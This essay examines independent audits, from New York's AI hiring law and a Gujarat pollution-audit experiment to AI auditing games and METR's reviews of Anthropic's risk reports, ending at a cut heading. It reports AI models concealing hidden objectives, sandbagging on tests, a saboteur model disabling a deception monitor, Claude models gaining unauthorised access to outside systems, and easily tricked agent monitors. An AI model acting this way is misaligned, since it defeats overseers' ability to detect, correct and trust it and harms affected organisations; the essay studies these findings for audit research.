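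The interviewees disagreed about what counted as an independent auditor. Many had audited companies they already worked with. Some thought an auditor could also advise the client on fixing problems, while others thought this would compromise the audit. A few early audits came from another department of the employer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the city left auditors to decide what access they needed, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list data reliability and the choice of metrics among the law's problems. Their firm, Eticas, sells software for producing these audits.

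Companies still made broad claims. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The law makes audit washing easier by requiring a document called a bias audit without defining what counts as a bad one.

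### The state checks the city

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's employer guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one.

The 17 possible violations do not give a violation rate, because some companies may have had more than one. Even so, a gap of 17 to one is hard to explain unless the city's checks were poor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

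According to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city struggled most when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. The regulator was in much the same position as the Cornell students. Complaints were unlikely to reveal these employers, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

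DCI Consulting reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has since committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. DCI advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. The firm sells bias audits, so it gains if employers take the warning seriously. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025.

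The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees. The study may leave out applicants whom software rejected, depending on how the city interprets "employees".

Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An Illinois employer therefore cannot comply just by publishing a bad audit result.

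### Has the law changed who gets hired?

None of these studies shows that Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer or less fair. Wright and colleagues argue that the question can't be answered under the law as written, because nobody knows how many employers use covered tools and the city keeps no central collection of audits. Comparing audits from one year to the next does not help much either. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of these successors used data from the same period as the earlier reports, and many lacked information on whether the software had changed.

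The law seems to have changed some companies' behaviour. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients had, for the first time, compiled a single document describing their AI system, which gave other staff a basis for questioning it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

Whether replacing the software helped applicants depends on what replaced it. Human recruiters discriminate too. A 2017 analysis of 28 studies, cited by Brookings, found no decline in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. Local Law 144 does not require employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters, so an applicant who reads that a program had an impact ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether a person would have been fairer.

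## A randomised experiment on who pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays its auditor. This may explain some of the weak audits in New York, but nobody has tested that explanation by auditing the same hiring tools under different terms. Economists have made that kind of comparison for factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, that randomly selected which factories kept choosing their own auditors.

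### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring yearly environmental audits of factories that were likely to pollute heavily. Each factory in the experiment hired a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

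The regulator trusted the audit reports so little that it barely reviewed them, although the written rules for auditors were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Factories could also choose their auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business than a strict one.

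### The reform package

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, 240 of them kept the old system and 233 got a new one, which changed several things together:

- The researchers picked an auditor for each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover proper measurement and a small profit.
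- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and sampled the same pollutants at the same spots.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

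Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors there. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The old system's reports on particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke, look implausible even on their own. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and most reported readings fell between 75% and 100% of it.

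| Share of particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 59% of the re-measurements were above the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings, so the pile-up of readings just inside the limit can't be explained by factories aiming to finish there to save money on filters. The re-measurements also included more very low readings than the auditors had reported. It seems that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything, even at clean factories.

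Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the factories in the new one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the drop.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, surveyors found that average readings at factories in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the fall at 28%. The 0.21 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and it drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Even so, neither the facial analysis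 audits nor New York's law has produced a comparable measurement of harm.

The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the reduction, mostly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator punished violations, which left factories just over the limit with little to fear from a truthful report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly over.

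### Which part did the work?

Every factory in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Measuring each change separately would have taken several more groups, each with a different combination, and 473 factories were too few for that.

The parts may also depend on each other. A factory that can't choose its auditor can still bribe the one it gets, unless someone else repeats the measurements. If factories still do the hiring, auditors will still want a reputation for leniency even when their measurements are repeated. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

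The experiment changed several things at once, including the source of the auditors' pay, but people who cite it sometimes attribute the results to payment alone. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, summarises it as showing that audits were more accurate when the money came from a common pool of government-distributed funds instead of from the audited firm. The researchers who ran the experiment raised the money themselves.

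The data hint that the accuracy bonus and the re-checks each had an effect of their own. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories in the old system if the colleges had recently re-checked one of their other clients.

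Gujarat gave up the central pool of outside money when it reformed its audits statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, factories now pay for their own audits again, but the price is fixed and software assigns the auditors at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's new national rules also provide for random assignment. However, Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that companies can still hire these auditors themselves to check their own compliance.

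### Payment and choice in other industries

Studies of other industries come closer to separating the effect of who pays the auditor from the effect of who chooses it, though without random assignment. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories that supplied multinational companies. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the multinational did, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before.

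The comparison is fairly careful because it compares audits of the same factory. The multinationals usually decided who would be audited and who would pay, so factories could rarely choose a lenient auditor. That may be why the effect is so much smaller than in Gujarat. But nobody re-inspected these factories, so the study could not measure how many violations all the auditors missed. In 2012, auditors certified the working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, and weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

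The evidence from credit ratings is less clear. The rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging bond issuers, as Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's had been stricter than Moody's, but the difference disappeared after the change. Its ratings rose only for bonds with high expected fees or weak credit, where the temptation to inflate them was greatest. However, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid, so the higher ratings may have been more accurate.

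South Korea has changed who chooses the auditor, but the company still pays. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, studied companies for which the regulator sometimes picked the financial auditor, and found no improvement in those periods. In 2019 the country introduced a broader system, in which a company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator then appoints one for three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found better financial reporting under this system.

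The two Korean studies cover different rules, and both had to judge audit quality indirectly, for example by whether a company's profits looked suspiciously smooth. Fees may also matter. Ji reports in *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years* that the average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won in 2021. Companies complained, while accountants attributed the rise to longer audits. Academics said the old fees had been too low for a normal audit, which was also the problem in Gujarat.

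### Who checks the re-checker?

American companies hire and pay their own financial auditors, but a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects a sample of the audits. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest audit firms, that share fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

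*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a commentary on a Columbia Law School blog, doubts that the auditors improved so quickly. It puts the odds of such a large fall between 2024 and 2025 happening by chance at one in 14,000. It also notes that the government had recently replaced nearly the whole board and cut its budget, and that firms can challenge findings in private before publication. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports that two smaller firms still had rates of 33% and 34%. The gap could reflect either real progress at the largest firms or leniency towards them, and outsiders can't tell which because the inspection process is confidential.

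Duflo and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own reform. It ran for only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The Gujarat researchers could prove that auditors were filing false reports because pollution has an agreed measure and a legal limit, and can be measured again cheaply. Some AI audits have close equivalents to these, but audits of frontier models mostly do not.

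Facial analysis comes closest to having an agreed measure. Two testers using the same photos and software should get the same error rate if they also agree on details such as how to count low-confidence answers. IBM and its auditors did not agree on such details. In Gujarat, auditors and the people who re-checked their work followed the same standard procedure.

Nothing similar exists for the risk that a frontier model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that a passing audit may overstate a model's safety, because auditors may not know how to test for a particular risk. If one evaluator finds a danger and another doesn't, the second may be lenient or less skilled, or may have used a different test. In Gujarat, by contrast, a large gap between two readings was good evidence of a false report.

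Factories also knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have run their filters harder on those days. Unannounced visits addressed this problem, but unannounced AI evaluations would not prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can detect a test from its content.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, and for many frontier risks the closest thing to a legal limit is a developer's own promise. Where there is no limit, an auditor can't falsely report that a company meets it, but it can still please a client by choosing easy tests or describing the results gently. Such bias would be much harder to detect than a cluster of readings at 149 milligrams.

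A limit also needs a regulator to enforce it. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten factories in the study during the year before the experiment. New York City's regulator missed most of the possible violations that state auditors later found.

Repeat measurements were cheap in Gujarat, where the sampling and laboratory work for a year's audit cost about 20,000 rupees, or $400. Released AI products can also be easy to retest, as the retest of facial analysis software showed. They are easier in one way, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

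Evaluations of unreleased models are harder to repeat. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Repeating weeks of interviews and document searches inside a company would also be expensive. A developer could at least keep the exact checkpoint that an evaluator tested and let someone else rerun a random fifth of the tests. This would catch invented or careless results, but not a poor choice of tests.

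Random assignment would be harder to copy in frontier AI. In 2009, 42 audit firms worked on the Gujarat factories in the study, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and few evaluators able to examine them. According to Brundage and colleagues, many of the experts hold shares in frontier AI companies, which shrinks the pool further. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's internal systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly, but the supply-chain audits suggest that familiarity makes auditors somewhat more lenient.

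METR refuses payment, and some proposals would pay AI auditors from a central fund, but these measures address only the fee. The Gujarat factories also lost the power to choose their auditor, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI still choose theirs.

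## Experiments on how much access auditors need

The Gujarat researchers could catch false reports because they had a second reading of the same chimney. Researchers who study AI audits can check auditors' findings against a flaw they planted themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. The organisers can score the auditors and vary how much access each team gets.

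### The argument that black-box access is not enough

The games are relevant to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which argues that black-box testing can reveal flaws but cannot rule them out. Nobody can try every possible input, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter and can miss a flaw that appears only on unusual inputs. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers is little help, because the explanations language models give often differ from the real cause.

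The paper gives the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. A black-box tester can only compare answers from many conversations, while a white-box tester can check whether the model's activations differ between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier could distinguish the two groups using the activations, this kind of pandering would be very unlikely.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Three of the authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access.

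### Anthropic's game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, described the game that later games imitated. The game relied on a known weakness in how chatbots learn. Many are trained with a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. Reward models have quirks, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them for a high score instead of giving a good answer.

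*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic planted the flaw. Anthropic first trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses that recommend films or to recipes that include chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit most of these quirks and to conceal that it was doing so.

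Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. Those three could inspect the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, studying activations and testing the model with unusual prompts.

Casper and colleagues would have predicted this result, but one team's failure is weak evidence. The teams consisted of different people. The winners also had both the weights and the data, so the result can't show which mattered more. The right prompts could also expose the flaw in the model's outputs. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue an unfinished text about "the assistant", 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the quirks. The fourth team may not have thought of such prompts, or its interface may not have allowed them.

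That trick may not work on a model better trained in concealment. In the replication, which used Meta's open model Llama 3.3, it almost never worked once the model had learned to resist questioning. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts that are easier to interpret, found one part that became active when the model exploited the quirks. No team audited the replicated model, so nobody knows whether this part would have led an auditor to the answer.

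### The British game

Britain's AI Security Institute ran a harder game about sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. A developer that underestimates a model because of sandbagging might release it with too few safeguards.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a "red team" prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, which the organisers could use to prove that the models had the ability. The other three were honest. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

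In the first phase, the auditors, a "blue team" of three or four people, had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models, which raised their score to two out of five, the same score they would have got by accusing every model.

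Some of their methods were much better than this score suggests:

- Reading transcripts and changing prompts failed, because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model.
- Probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in activations, correctly pointed to one sandbagger on many tests. However, the double negatives also set them off.
- Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test in question restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

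An auditor who only wants to measure how capable a model is can therefore fine-tune it first. Fine-tuning is less useful for finding out whether the model is deceptive, and it may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to write a perfect answer for the model to learn from. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

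Only one blue team played, under time limits, so the game cannot give a reliable success rate for any method.

### Testing the tools on 56 models

Auditing games with human auditors are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the humans with an AI agent and ran it on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent investigated a model, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

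| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper AI | 58.0% |
| The model's own guesses at what a user would write, prompted by a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's answers, written by a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altered activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

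The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they need no access to the model's weights, but an ordinary chat window does not offer them. Most of their value came from the helper AI, which wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

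An agent with a white-box tool could do everything the chat-only agent could, so it must have done worse because the tool distracted it. When models' activations were altered, their outputs described faults the models did not have, and the agent investigated those faults. In another case, the activations pointed to competitive programming, which was a good clue because the hidden behaviour was faking solutions to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better auditor might have used the same evidence well. The results therefore partly reflect the agent's skill, not just the value of access.

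Black-box auditing also works better on some flaws than on others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in a set of clinical models and measured how often each model's chain of thought mentioned the bias. This rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of black-box audits. Auditors who cannot read the chain of thought would miss these mentions.

### Knowing how a company uses its models

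An auditor may also need to know where to look. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. One saboteur was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor and changed it so that it no longer checked for deception.

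An automated auditor tested all five models. Samuel Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, then read the most suspicious transcripts and identified every model correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own reports and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts but missed it when summarising thousands of them, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

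Bowman did not need to study the models' activations. However, the models misbehaved mostly on tasks resembling Anthropic's internal work, which an outsider might not have known how to imitate. The test was also fairly easy, because the saboteur models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and some of it spread to unrelated programming tasks.

Company materials can make tests more realistic, which matters because models may behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and code. The tests became harder to distinguish from real use, and their realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, so in this case the extra realism did not reveal a hidden problem.

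### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

How researchers planted a flaw could matter more than the auditor's tools. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. This 29-point gap is larger than the 22.5-point gap between ordinary chat and the best tool.

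Natural flaws could be harder to find than planted ones, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave a concentrated trace in its activations, while a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. They could also be easier to find. The sandbagging models in the British experiment had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, whereas a model that sandbagged deliberately might write the plan in its chain of thought. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so these success rates are poor estimates of how often auditors would find a natural flaw in a frontier model.

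AuditBench is also more lenient than real audits. Every model in it has a flaw, and the agent loses nothing for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. It does not penalise wrongly flagging honest models, which was the main reason the British auditors failed.

On this evidence, Casper and colleagues were right about fine-tuning, which succeeded in the British game where no prompt could. Their case for outside-the-box access also looks plausible, because the winners of Anthropic's game used training data. The evidence for studying activations is weaker so far, since the tools gave false alarms and often did worse than well-designed prompts. None of the games tested whether white-box access can show that a model has no flaw, though this may be its most important advantage in theory.

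### What developers risk

Giving auditors deep access could expose a developer's most valuable property to theft. A thief with a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it and remove its safeguards. Details of the training method would help a competitor even without the weights.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. Part of it looks like this:

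| Access | Theft of the model | Copying the method | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing weights, including fine-tuning | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |
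| Evaluation results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even black-box access carries some risk of theft, because a competitor can train a copy on a large number of the model's answers. The ability to change weights is the most dangerous kind of access overall, but it includes fine-tuning, which was the British auditors' most useful method. Fine-tuning a separate copy through a restricted interface is much safer than being able to alter the model that customers use.

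The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of theft. RUSI consulted 39 people, including some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. Most of the real incidents in the report did not involve evaluators. The closest case was in 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

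RUSI's proposed safeguards include:

- secure hardware from which nobody can export the weights
- logs of what evaluators do
- passwords and keys that expire automatically
- a security check of the evaluator before it gets access
- a duty to report breaches.

Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs an auditor's white-box tests on the developer's servers, so the weights never leave them. Alternatively, auditors could work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors work under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules, which could also apply to AI auditors.

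These measures mainly guard against people. RUSI says little about misbehaviour by the model being tested, which can make an evaluation a security risk. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet while working in or with a third party's test environment, then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

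### METR's two security incidents

METR had two security incidents in 2026, but only the first was a successful break-in. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app built largely by AI. A bug silently disabled the app's login. An attacker found the server and obtained the key to METR's account with an AI developer by asking an agent for it. According to METR (2026), the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often cause heavy, erratic usage, and because the developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill.

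In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database query tool with a bug that could reveal unpublished results. The database also wrongly included some sensitive data from AI models. METR took the tool offline when it learned of the attack, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually reported. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or seen any private data.

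METR already had strict rules for confidential work. It wrote in February 2026 that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and that staff refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Restricting access in this way limited the damage when a researcher's server was hacked in March, because that researcher had no access to sensitive material. It was less reliable in May, when sensitive data had ended up in a database meant for ordinary data.

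METR has since hired a head of security, moved its public services onto separate systems, begun reviewing apps before researchers put them online, and added spending alerts where it could. METR wrote the account of the incidents itself and made minor wording changes after showing it to several AI companies, but it is unusually frank about the mistakes.

Neither incident involved white-box access. The stolen key worked only for public models, and the exposed database held test results, so limiting evaluators to black-box access would not have prevented either one. Evaluators who work on a developer's own machines, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, don't keep as much sensitive data on their own servers. But this also gives the developer more control over what evidence the evaluators can take away.

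## METR's assessments, from a four-company pilot to work inside Anthropic

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It started as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, and took its present name that December.

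At first METR mostly measured what AI agents could do on a computer. In 2024 it clarified that it had not claimed to audit anyone. Some people had assumed that because it worked with the leading developers, it was supervising them and would give a warning if it saw anything dangerous. Nondisclosure agreements covered its early work with developers, and it had lacked the access it thought a proper evaluation required.

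### METR's money and its ties to developers

METR is funded mainly by donations and has accepted no money from AI companies. Its donors include charitable foundations, private individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. In the six months to August 2026, they committed about $71 million. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European Commission's AI Office. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, and it promises to disclose in each assessment any conflict of interest it could not remove.

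Developers do give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they measure and charge for model use. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt more than METR's assessment of that developer. In March 2026 an attacker used up roughly $600,000 worth of credits, which gives an idea of the scale.

Friendships, like money, could bias METR's assessments. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that this understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, Gyges points out, and by that standard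 METR would probably have to withdraw. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, and they may even help, since employees might talk more openly to people they know, but readers can't tell whether the ties softened an assessment.

### A pilot with four developers

In late 2025, METR (2025) set out to periodically assess each developer as a whole instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on whether the industry posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its models. METR had argued since January 2025 that testing models before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

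The first of these industry reports, the "Frontier Risk Report", covered February and March 2026. For it, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and raw chains of thought. METR researcher David Rein also spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its AI agents.

METR wanted to know whether a "rogue deployment" could happen, meaning that AI agents would start running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. It divided the question as a detective might:

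- **Means:** are the models capable enough to start one?
- **Motive:** would they ever act on goals that nobody gave them?
- **Opportunity:** do the company's permissions and monitoring leave them room to try?

A rogue deployment needs all of these, so a developer can prevent it by removing any one of them. A company that is unsure what its models would do given the chance can still restrict their permissions.

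According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, METR concluded that models at all four companies could start "minimal rogue deployments", for example to acquire more computing power. At Anthropic, Rein found that agents had expansive permissions, that some cloud jobs ran outside the monitoring, and that the monitors were trivial to trick. However, the models were too bad at other parts of the process to do meaningful damage yet.

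METR acknowledged several limits. A company could have left the pilot without the public learning of it, so readers cannot know whether only four companies joined. The companies could also redact information, and the published report leaves out some unflattering claims. These limits would tend to make the developers look better than they are, so they cast more doubt on the reassuring part of the conclusion, that the models could not do much damage, than on the alarming part.

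### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues how much danger its models pose and why. Such a review is closer to an audit in the strict sense than model testing is, because the company has made a claim that METR can check.

METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, came out in October 2025. Anthropic's report had argued that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, so METR could see what had been withheld from the public.

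A second review, in March 2026, covered the same kind of risk from Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on the same material, Anthropic gave METR five passages redacted from the public report, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) reviewed the original report and a later version that it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version.

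In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. In May METR accepted this conclusion but rejected the report's argument for it. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording of the questions may have affected the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these.

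METR also found that Anthropic's reasoning covered what would happen if AI took over research completely, but missed that AI could speed up research substantially well before then, which could also be dangerous.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. From Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. This evidence appeared after the model's release, when customers were already using it. The lack of public reports is also weak evidence about what happens inside a developer, where automated AI research would probably appear first.

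METR published two versions of this review as well, one of the report as it stood and one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. It advised readers to use the first. That was sensible, because a review of the corrected report alone would have hidden the original mistakes.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

In October 2026 METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on misalignment, which is when a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the company's August report and called their review relatively lightweight.

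Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mostly on the limits of the models' abilities, a reason that will stop applying as models improve, and only a little on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

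Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

Anthropic did not block this blunt criticism, which is some evidence that it was not using its veto to protect its image. But the evidence is limited because METR still thought the risk was low. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have done if METR had judged the risk to be high, and a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a draft before the company sees it.

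### The pledges of September and the terms of October

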